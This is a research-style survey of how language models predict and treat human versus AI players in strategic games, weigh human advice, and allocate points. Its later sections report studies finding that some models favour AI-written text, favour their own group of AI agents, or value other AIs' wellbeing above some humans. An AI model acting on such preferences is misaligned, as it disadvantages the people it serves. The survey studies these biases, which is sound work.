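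The revision makes a large difference to play. In a group of 18, the guess that exactly hits the target, once it is itself counted in the average, is 23.5 against the novices and 12.4 against the experts. These figures apply if the opponents start a new game without hearing the result of the first. If they hear it, they will probably guess lower, as Nagel's students did, so the player has to predict how they will learn as well as whether they are novices or experts.

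### Predicting a partner without acting on it

A model can fail to use evidence because it misreads it or because it reads it correctly but doesn't act on it. GPT-4 failed in the second way when *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on ten rounds of a game called the battle of the sexes. Two players each choose football or ballet and earn nothing unless their choices match. If both choose football, one player earns 10 and the other earns 7, and if both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed.

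People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a partner that alternated, it chose its own favorite every time. The two matched in half the rounds, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points instead of the 8.5 it would have averaged by following the pattern.

When Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it was only observing the game. They then asked for a prediction before every choice, a method they call social chain-of-thought, and GPT-4 itself began to alternate in round 5.

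The method also worked with human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against GPT-4 with the prediction step matched its choice more often in the battle of the sexes and scored higher. They were also more likely to think they were playing a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, the step slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores. These outcomes show that GPT-4 became a better partner, but not how accurately it predicted people.

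Play that never changes can also be correct. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who defected once and then cooperated in every later round. Defecting earns the most against someone who will cooperate regardless, so this isn't necessarily a failure to learn from the later rounds. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance exactly what this partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds. GPT-4 did start cooperating again after they pointed out that the other player might make mistakes.

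The other models in the study, including Claude 2 and Llama 2, were of the same generation or older, and none is close to current systems.

### Falling guesses and steady contributions

In repeated guessing games, falling guesses don't necessarily show that a model has learned much about its opponents. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025) analyzed games between old models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM, with no human players. Most of the models started at level 0 or 1. By the sixth round, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude guessed close to 0.

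Lu then put GPT-3.5 and PaLM into groups of ten. Ten copies of PaLM kept guessing about 50 for five rounds, but PaLM's guesses fell when the group included even one copy of GPT-3.5. Lu concludes that mixed groups learn faster, and suggests that the same might be true of school classes. A simpler explanation is that ten players who all guess 50 share the prize every round, so none of them loses. If GPT-3.5 guesses lower, it wins the prize and the others see a better number.

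Lu's games against opponents who always guess 0 are a better test, because they have a correct answer. In one version, five copies of GPT-3.5, which all guessed the same number, played against five such opponents. If the copies guess q, the average is q/2 and the target is q/3, which is closer to 0 than to q, so every positive guess loses. Lu had told the models that some opponents would always guess 0, and after the first round the full record showed how many. GPT-3.5 still moved towards 0 only gradually, and earned nothing in any of the five rounds. PaLM, the weaker reasoner by Lu's measure, sometimes went straight to 0 in the second round when most opponents always guessed 0. A player's guesses can therefore fall smoothly towards the equilibrium, as if it were learning, even when it ignores most of the information in the record.

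Teo's evidence that models do not update has a similar weakness. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 in 360 combinations of settings, covering six model sizes, five temperatures, two degrees of numerical compression, two kinds of training and three ways of framing the game. The link between a model's size and its level of reasoning has exceptions. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, and the 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 1 or about 44.5, depending on the degree of compression.

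The claim that a model keeps its level throughout a game comes only from the ten-round public goods game, since the models played the guessing game once. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose by 0.13 to 0.24 on average. But people give less over time partly because they see others giving less, whereas each model played with other instances of itself, whose contributions were also steady. Even a player who learned perfectly from such partners would have no reason to give less.

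Teo also told the models what the others contributed on average. For each extra token from the others, the largest model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, close to the range for people who match others' contributions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. The largest model could therefore respond to other players' behavior when a prompt stated it plainly. It remains doubtful whether it would have worked out that behavior from a series of rounds.

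### What newer models learn from a history

Newer and larger models do adapt to opponents during a game, in some cases better than people. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model in 40-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs, and did better as the opponent's reasoning became deeper. People did slightly worse against the deeper programs, and DeepSeek did much worse.

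Sohail and colleagues then used the choices to estimate, round by round, how deeply each player believed its opponent was reasoning. GPT-5 played one level above the opponent in all three cases, while people clearly did so only against the simplest program. This evidence is weaker than the scores because the analysis leaves out the 45% of rounds in which no single belief stood out, and because players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher.

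A second game shows how much has changed since GPT-4. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time and earned 0.37 points per round. When Sohail and colleagues had it predict the employer's move first, it earned 0.56, about the same as people did (0.55). GPT-5 earned 0.53 without being prompted to predict the employer's move.

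Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, looked for the source of such differences. They used records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors, each against one of 15 bots, and had four language models play the same bots. Seven of the bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time. The other eight tried to find and exploit patterns in the player's moves.

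To describe how each player chose, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and keeps the better ones. Here, better programs were simpler and more accurate at predicting choices they had not been fitted to. For each player, the researchers examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best.

| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent | Numbers tracked | Did the two hardest adaptive bots exploit the player? |
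|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move | 3 | Yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each other move | 9 | No |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | 27 | No |

A bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so a simple count of its moves makes it look random. Counting which move follows which predicts its next move exactly. People still beat the simpler bots, perhaps because their program also learns which of their own moves have worked after each combination of previous moves.

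Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed bots. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the games went on, possibly because it could not use a long record.

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, because a program can predict choices without working the way the player does. None of the programs models what the opponent expects of the player, which fits poorly with Sohail and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 can outthink a level-2 opponent. The studies used different versions of GPT-5, different opponents and different starting assumptions. Sohail and colleagues fitted models that already included several levels of reasoning, while AlphaEvolve would add levels only if they improved its programs.

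GPT-5.4, a recent model, can still be poor at working out an opponent's beliefs. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs that learn from the player's moves. The programs' calculations are known exactly, so the researchers could compare GPT-5.4's estimates of a program's expectations with the actual ones.

GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimates, and in 96.3% when Xie and colleagues gave it the correct figures. In a larger set of games, its estimates from the history were less accurate than guessing 50% every time. GPT-5.4 therefore had trouble forming correct beliefs but acted well on them, whereas GPT-4 had predicted its partner correctly in the battle of the sexes and then failed to act on the prediction. However, GPT-5.4's opponents were much harder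 to predict than a partner who alternates.

A case study in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks a model's belief about its opponent as it reasons about its move in round 14. The opponent always cooperated. For the first ten sentences, the model repeated the rules and showed no sign of having identified the opponent's type. The probability it gave to the right type rose only when it summarized the opponent's past moves, and removing that summary changed its later predictions. This is a single example, but it suggests that a model has to use the game's history in its reasoning to identify its opponent, not just have it in the prompt.

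These experiments varied how the opponent played but not how it was labelled. They show that recent models can revise an expectation about an unnamed opponent. This is easier than giving up an expectation prompted by the word "humans".

### Systems that start with a model of human play

Other AI systems learn what to expect of people from records of human play. Researchers have often used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, to test how much this helps. As *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes it, two players put onions in pots, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both get the same reward for each dish. If they try to step onto the same square, neither moves, so each has to predict where the other will go.

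Carroll and colleagues introduced this test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Some of their agents trained only with copies of themselves. Others trained with an imitation of human players, built by behavior cloning, in which a program learns from recorded games how likely people are to make each move in each situation. The self-trained agents did very well with their own copies, but when paired with a human imitation, they did significantly worse than agents trained with one. The advantage of human data was smaller with real people. An agent that planned ahead benefited only when it had an exact model of its partner.

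Imitations of this kind often rest on little data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) used only 28 to 31 recorded games for each of four kitchens. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by training an agent with a varied population of artificial partners, some of them deliberately unskilled. This agent did better with people than one trained with a human imitation, which suggests that training with many kinds of partner can help more than training with a rough model of the typical one.

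Later work uses both approaches. *BCR-DRL* (2024) uses imitations of human players to reward an agent for behavior that suits its partner. It also reports improvements in a separate test where the stand-in for the human acted partly at random, so some of the method's benefit doesn't depend on an accurate model of human players.

A human model is especially useful in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances and move at the same time. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent for the version without messages using no human data, and found that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human games. The answer was human-regularized planning, which looks for good moves but penalizes those that people would rarely make. Let h(a) be the probability that a person would choose move a, U(a) its expected payoff and w the weight on human habits.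 The planner chooses a with probability

P(a) = h(a) exp(U(a)/w) / Σ h(b) exp(U(b)/w).

If people were equally likely to make every move, this would be the quantal response formula with lambda equal to 1/w. Suppose that people choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, although B pays one unit more. The planner then chooses B 40% of the time when w is 1 and 93% of the time when w is 0.25. The same formula can predict the other players, who have habits but also respond to the stakes.

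In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered two agents of this kind, both called Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Cicero, a successor from the same year, added written negotiation. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league. These results are for whole systems, so they do not show how much of the success came from the human model.

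In ordinary chess, an engine can beat people without a model of how they play, because a strong move is strong against any opponent. A model of human play helps with other aims, such as predicting people's moves or matching their skill. Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, learned from online games at particular skill levels and predicts about half of people's moves, more than conventional engines do. Allie, a later system, adjusts how far it looks ahead to match its opponent. In online games against people, its playing strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average.

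Hamade and colleagues (2024) measured the gain more directly in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using team versions of chess in which a strong engine has to share the play with a much weaker partner. Engines adapted to such partners beat a leading conventional engine in these games, although they were weaker at normal chess and their adjustments would have been mistakes with a perfect partner.

### The cost of a wrong model

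A player who exploits a predicted weakness is less protected against opponents who don't have that weakness. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* notes that a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower one. A player capable of reasoning further can be exploited in the same way if they underestimate the opponent.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a defeat, and predicts that the opponent will play rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the prediction is right. But an opponent who notices can play scissors every time, and the player then loses 1 point per round. The equilibrium strategy, which plays all three moves with equal probability, averages zero points per round whatever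 the opponent does.

Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third is a good compromise. It earns 0.17 per round if the prediction is right and loses at most 0.33 if it is wrong. That is two-thirds of the gain from always playing paper, with a third of the risk, because rock beats scissors.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) turned this idea into a general method, the restricted Nash response. The player solves a game against an imagined opponent who follows the predicted strategy with probability c and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the player most. The resulting strategy is an equilibrium strategy when c is 0 and a best response to the prediction when c is 1.

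| Confidence in the prediction (c) | Strategy | Average gain if the prediction is right | Worst average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 67% | One-third each | 0 | 0 |
| 67% to 89% | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 89% | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

In two-player poker, strategies computed in this way still exploited the opponent's suspected habits and were much harder to exploit than best responses. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* describes another approach, in which the player risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Both methods let a player act on the belief that an opponent is weak while limiting the losses if that belief is wrong.

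They depend on the fact that, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. The guessing game with a large group offers no such guarantee, because a player who guesses 0 among ordinary students loses. Even a player who guesses low to be safe is betting that the others will guess low too.

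## Treatment of human advice and human interests outside strategic games

Kim warned that models which expect shallow play from people might also discount what people tell them. A model that guesses 20 would still have to treat shallow play as a sign of weak reasoning in general, assume that weak reasoners give bad advice on the subject at hand, and then give their advice less weight than it deserves. Kim also worried that models might dominate decisions, but for that a model would also have to act as if the better reasoner should decide.

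None of these steps follows from the one before. A high guess is poor evidence of weak reasoning, and a cardiologist's guess is no evidence of how well she reads a heart scan. People also know things that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as where they feel pain or what they prefer to eat.

Authority to decide does not depend on skill. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon understands the odds better. If a user tells an AI agent not to delete a folder, the agent can comply without agreeing, because the user gave an instruction, not a prediction. An agent could also rate human reasoning highly and delete the folder anyway. A low estimate of how well people play games could at most justify discounting their advice, and only on questions where their accuracy is also low.

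### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a model has answered a yes-or-no question and has a probability p of being right. An adviser who is right with probability a disagrees. If their errors are unrelated, Bayes' rule changes the odds that the model is right to

p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a.

With p at 88% and a at 80%, the odds that the model's answer is right fall from 7.3 to 1.8, a probability of 65%. The model should keep its answer but be much less sure of it. A single adviser should change the answer only if a is higher than p. Nine independent advisers who all disagree with the model should change it if each is right more than about 55.5% of the time. So a model may be weighing advice correctly when it keeps its answer against one person or changes it after nine disagree.

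In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 300 questions of each of three kinds. The prompts attributed a single answer to between one and nine friends, domain experts or other LLMs. In a second version, one person and one LLM disagreed, and the researchers looked at which one the model followed when it changed its original answer.

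| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong LLMs | Changes that sided with an expert against an LLM | Changes that sided with a friend against an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

The models gave human experts far more weight than they gave other LLMs. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine LLMs, but a single friend usually had less influence than a single LLM. When human and LLM advice directly conflicted, the models changed their answers only 4% to 13% of the time, so the last two columns describe a small share of the trials.

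The advice was right half the time under every label, so it deserved no weight. But the prompts did not mention this, and a model could reasonably assume that domain experts do better than chance. Bajaj and Tiganj also recorded how far incorrect advice shifted the log-odds of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the reading questions. The shift was 7.97 for nine experts, 3.70 for nine LLMs and 2.31 for nine friends. If the nine advisers had answered independently, these shifts would be appropriate if each expert were right 71% of the time, each LLM 60% and each friend 56%.

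By those figures, the friends are only slightly less reliable than the LLMs, and all three groups are less reliable than the model itself, which was right almost 90% of the time without advice. The figures are rough, because a model's probabilities may be badly calibrated and real experts tend to make the same mistakes. Whether 56% is unfair to friends depends on how often ordinary people answer these questions correctly, which the experiment did not measure.

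The human label also made little difference in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. The models followed a wrong human majority 11.8% of the time, not significantly different from the 13.3% for unlabelled peers. By contrast, they followed a wrong majority from an arbitrary rival group only 4.2% of the time, and one from another model family 6.9%. The paper suggests that training in deference to people may have offset the models' usual tendency to give outsiders less weight, or that the models assumed the unlabelled peers were human. Most of the differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Every majority was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether models give too little weight to people who are right.

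### Betting on a track record

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed models ten past predictions by a human expert and by an algorithm, along with the real outcomes. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them for the next prediction, in tasks such as diagnosing heart disease or forecasting students' performance.

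The researchers tested eight models in 2024 and six newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in January 2026. The next table shows probabilities for a typical task, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model.

| Models | Bet on the human when the human had the better record | Bet on the algorithm when the algorithm had the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
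| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

As Kim feared, the smaller models of 2024 usually bet against a human expert whose record was plainly better than the algorithm's. By 2026, the models mostly bet on whichever had the better record, and their remaining bias towards the algorithm was just short of statistical significance.

Ten predictions are a small sample, so betting on the source with the weaker record can be reasonable if earlier evidence favours it. For example, a model might start with evidence equivalent to 40 earlier cases for each source, with algorithms right 80% of the time and experts 60%. If the algorithm then gets five out of ten predictions right and the expert gets nine, the model should estimate their accuracies at 74% and 66% and still bet on the algorithm. But this justification does not fit the 2024 models, which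 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points out of 100 on average, when Bo and colleagues asked them directly.

On average, the newer models rated the algorithm and the expert almost equally, although they rated the algorithm higher more often than the expert. So the models' bets became fairer to people while their stated opinions shifted towards algorithms. A model's answer to a direct question about trust poorly predicts how it will use a track record.

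GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were tested in both this experiment and Kim's. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same guess against humans and AIs, but in every task it was more likely to bet on the better source when that source was the algorithm. GPT-4 Turbo guessed higher against humans than against AIs, but it did not consistently favour the algorithm and generally identified the better source. Results from two old models are not conclusive, but if expecting humans to play shallowly led models to discount human advice, GPT-4 Turbo should have favoured the algorithm and GPT-3.5 Turbo should not have.

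The 2024 bets seem to conflict with Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that models trust human experts over LLMs, but the two studies used different tasks, models and labels. Bajaj and Tiganj compared a "domain expert" with an ordinary LLM, so their human label also indicated skill. In Bo and colleagues' ratings, the 2024 models trusted an "expert algorithm" more than an "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" less. To reconcile the two studies, researchers would have to present the same models with humans and AIs that have matching qualifications, both with and without a track record.

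They would also need a standard for the right amount of trust. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) provides one. It tells the model how accurate its adviser is on questions about latitude, then compares the change in the model's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The adviser was always another LLM, so the comparison does not yet cover human advice.

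### A preference for AI-written text

A model can also disadvantage people when nothing labels them as human. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between products, academic papers or films from short descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item. A person had written one, and one of the five models had written the other from the item's details or, for films, the title and year. Each model received every pair in both orders because some tended to pick whichever came first.

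Both descriptions were of the same item, so choosing one over the other could not get the buyer a better product. The AI's description could still have been clearer or more informative, so the researchers had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, judge pairs of descriptions without knowing who had written each one.

| Item | AI writer | People chose the AI's version | Models chose the AI's version |
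|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues argue that if the AI's text were really better, people should notice it too, so people's preference for it is a plausible upper limit on what quality can explain. By that standard, quality explains none of the models' preference for AI-written product descriptions, because people liked the human-written ones more. Quality could explain about 40% of the models' preference for GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, measured as the excess over 50%.

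The argument depends on the quality of the human comparison, which the researchers themselves call preliminary. It used only thirteen assistants, who were not shopping for themselves. People might also overlook real advantages that a model detects, such as a useful detail near the end of a long description. But the 53-point gap on GPT-4's product descriptions is hard to attribute to missed details alone.

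The preference does not seem to come from models favoring their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analyzed 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model favored its own text more than the other models favored that text. The estimated difference was 1.9 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the data make a difference much above 4 points unlikely. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest, but the data are public and the calculation is easy to repeat.

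Models can share a preference for certain kinds of text without making any judgement about people. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. Someone who writes unusual prose could therefore lose out to an AI even if the model choosing between them estimated human ability accurately.

Explicit labels can push models in the opposite direction. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each piece. Human participants and 13 models then chose the version that better matched the style, with authorship labels that were correct, swapped or absent.

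| Judges | Chose the AI's version without labels | With correct labels | When labelled as human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The texts were identical in all three conditions, so the labels caused the differences. Relabelling the AI's version as human writing raised its share by 34.3 points among the models and 13.7 points among people. Haverals and Martin found a similar result when they replaced the original labels, which named Queneau and GPT-4, with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". A model generally biased against human ability should have favoured a text less when it was labelled as human writing.

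Both findings can be true, because a model might favour the style of AI prose and still mark a text down when it is told that an AI wrote it. The kind of text also matters, since without labels the models had no preference for GPT-4's literary exercises but strongly preferred its product descriptions. Putting true and false labels on the product descriptions would show whether style or stated authorship has more influence when the two conflict.

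Labels do not affect every judgment in this way. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labelling a comment as human or AI writing made little difference to how models judged its logical fallacies, though people were more easily misled by fallacies when the comment was labelled as human. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that many models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it. The same models' apparent preference for their own unlabelled work disappeared once the researchers controlled for its quality and for how strictly each model graded. A model may therefore lower its scores for work labelled as AI and raise them for work labelled as its own, but neither effect measures how highly it rates people's reasoning.

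### Dividing points between humans and AIs

A model could judge human advice accurately and still give too little weight to people's interests. An allocation task such as the dictator game can reveal this because, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) points out, the recipient is powerless. Thinking that the recipient reasons poorly therefore gives the divider no extra reason to give less.

Wang and colleagues had 64 AI agents divide points between two others. The agents received no points themselves, so this experiment also removes self-interest. The agents, which mostly ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, played students at one school. They knew the recipients' groups but not their identities, and the recipients did not learn who had made the choice.

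In one version, the 13 options ranged from 18 points for the first recipient and 6 for the second, through 12 each, to 7 for the first and 18 for the second. Other versions changed how much one recipient lost for each point the other gained. When both recipients belonged to the same group, so that the agents could not favour one group over the other, they chose splits near the middle. One agent picked an option that took 2 points from each recipient, explaining that it was equal, although other options had a higher total. When the recipients came from different groups, the same agent gave 19 points to the member of its own group and took 14 from the other recipient.

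The favoritism appeared in all three versions of the task, but disappeared in each when the other group was human. The human group did better than the rival AIs, whereas it should have done worse if models gave human interests less weight because they thought people reasoned badly.

The task does not completely rule out the possibility that agents acted on beliefs about how others would treat them. Each agent was told that its own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. An agent might have favored its own group because it expected the rival AIs to favor theirs, and been fair to humans because it expected them to be fair. Anonymity prevented anyone from rewarding or punishing a particular agent, but they could still treat a group the way they expected that group to treat them.

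*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows how much such expectations can matter. AI agents in groups with arbitrary labels divided ten points, either between two others or with the option of keeping some. When they could keep nothing, as in Wang and colleagues' task, they typically gave their own group about 6 points more than the other group on the basis of the label alone. When they could keep points, the gap fell to about 2. Agents showed much more favoritism after watching ten rounds of it, and almost none after watching equal treatment.

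Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behavior they had seen. Favoritism in an allocation task is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed preference, since the favoritism may depend on what an agent believes is normal. The newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly whether or not they saw a label. These models may have no favoritism for a human label to remove, but the study had no human recipients, so it did not test how they divide points between a person and an AI.

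Other evidence suggests that some models put AIs ahead of some people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used many forced choices to estimate how much models value different outcomes, then calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues' result, which came from a smaller version of the same model.

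However, Wang and colleagues described a human group with no individual features, while *Utility Engineering* also asked about specific individuals. A model might treat an unnamed human fairly and still rank an AI above a particular person it has learned to rate poorly. Such a ranking would be a bias against that person, but not evidence of a bias against humans as a group.

Concern for AIs need not come at people's expense. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that five recent models often acted with consideration towards other AIs, for example by supporting one that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards models from their own family. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared ten models' choices in moral dilemmas. Justice and privacy ranked about six places higher among the models' priorities when an action affected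 humans than when it affected AIs. The paper suggests that these values may have no clear meaning for an AI, so the difference need not show greater concern for people.

To find out whether current models favor AIs over people, researchers would have to make humans and AIs compete for the same benefit. They could ask a model to share a good with an unnamed human and an unnamed AI, vary how much the model gives up by sharing, and tell it that neither recipient can affect it later. Even then, an equal split would be right only if an AI can benefit from the good as much as a person can, which nobody yet knows.

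## Tests that separate calibration from bias

A model that guesses 20 against humans and 0 against AIs may be right about both groups, wrong about one, or repeating two numbers it learned in training. It may also reason badly from sound expectations, or choose numbers that help one side win. No single experiment can distinguish all these possibilities, but eight tests together can. Most of them adapt experiments that economists have run on people. Running all eight on one model takes about as many answers as Kim collected from 28 models.

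### Win rates against real guesses

The most direct test is to calculate what the model's guess would have won. A researcher draws random groups from a large set of first-round guesses by real people, adds the model's guess to each group and counts how often it wins, with a tie counting as a share of a win. Doing the same for every other number from 0 to 100 shows which guess wins most often. The payoff lost is the difference between that guess's win rate and the model's, multiplied by the prize. Repeating the test with guesses made by AI models gives the same figures for the AI label.

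Suppose people guess 10, 22, 33, 50 or 67 with equal probability, and a player faces two of them for a $10 prize. The opponents can make only 25 equally likely pairs of guesses, so anyone can check the results by hand.

| Guess | Distance from the best whole number (21) | Wins out of 25 | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 5 | $5.20 |
| 12 | 9 | 16 | $0.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 16 | $0.80 |
| 21 | 0 | 18 | $0 |
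| 24 | 3 | 15 | $1.20 |
| 33 | 12 | 8.3 | $3.87 |

A player who guesses 12 loses no more than one who guesses 20, and less than one who guesses 24, which often comes second to the popular guess of 22. The distance between a guess and the best guess can therefore be a poor measure of how much the player loses by it.

A calibrated model loses little payoff against either human or AI opponents. A model that underrates people guesses too high against human groups, and one that overrates AIs guesses too low against AI groups. Guessing too high loses as much payoff as guessing too low, so the researcher should also report whether the guess was above or below the best guess.

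*Not Yet* (2026) used two sets of opponents for Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their troops among battlefields and win each one where they outnumber the opponent. The second of two tournaments added strategies written by language models, which made it possible to separate strategic skill from the effect of facing different opponents. People did better than the models, many of which submitted simple, stereotyped allocations.

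Win rates can be misleading if the task also requires other skills. In the guessing contests that Huang and colleagues used, the prompt included the group averages from earlier rounds, so the win rates partly measure learning. With 1,000 contests, a win rate of 17% has a margin of error of just over 2 percentage points. The gap between GPT-4.1 at 17% and Claude Opus 5 at 16% could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, at 8%, is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

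The same benchmark also shows why a test needs a condition with no opponent label. The prompt for its first-round task mentioned only "other players". The guesses of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra were both 35.5 points away from the human distribution on average. A model that always guesses 0 would be exactly that far from people who average 35.5. If these two models did always guess 0, they treat unnamed players as perfectly rational, and a higher guess under the label "humans" would be a correction in the right direction.

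### The whole distribution of expected guesses

A model's guess reveals very little about how it predicts others will play. A researcher can learn more by asking it for the probability that a randomly chosen opponent will guess 0, 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on, and grading the answer with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report exactly what they believe.

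The quadratic rule is a common example. For each possible outcome, it squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The penalty is the sum of these squares. Suppose a forecaster believes that an opponent has a 20% chance of guessing below 10, a 50% chance of guessing from 10 to 39 and a 30% chance of guessing 40 or more. The table compares the quadratic rule with a simpler one, in which the forecaster's reward is the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

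| Stated probabilities | Expected penalty, quadratic rule | Expected reward, simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% (honest) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A forecaster gets the lowest penalty under the quadratic rule by reporting its true expectations, but under the simpler rule it does better by pretending to be certain. A model that learned to do well under the simpler rule would seem to hold a crude stereotype of people even if its actual expectations were sound.

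In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, students predicted the choices of 17 others by placing 17 tokens in 20 bins, and their chance of a bonus rose with the number of tokens that matched real choices. This scoring rule is easy to explain, but it isn't strictly proper. With a single opponent, a player would do best to put the token in the most likely bin, however unsure they were. The bins also need changing for AI opponents, because the lowest one ran from 0 to 5 and would not distinguish an AI that guesses 0 from one that guesses 5. The quadratic rule and the ranked probability score are both proper, but the latter is better for numerical guesses because it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one.

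The researcher then compares the stated distribution with the group's actual guesses, and the model's guess with the best response to its stated distribution. Suppose a model predicts that 17 students will average 36 and guesses 20, and the students average 36.7. The best response to its prediction was 23.5, and the best response to the students' actual guesses was 24.0. Of the model's 4-point error, 0.5 points came from its prediction and 3.5 came from not choosing the best response to that prediction. A model biased against people would instead predict an average well above the real one.

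Researchers should ask for beliefs and guesses in separate conversations, so that a model can't adjust one to fit the other. They should also ask for the distribution directly instead of inferring it from repeated choices. In single-round games, the distributions that Claude Opus 5 described were 8.9 points away from the human ones on average, while its repeated choices were 26.7 points away. That gap partly reflects the prompt for the choices, which told the model it was a player but didn't ask it to act like a typical human.

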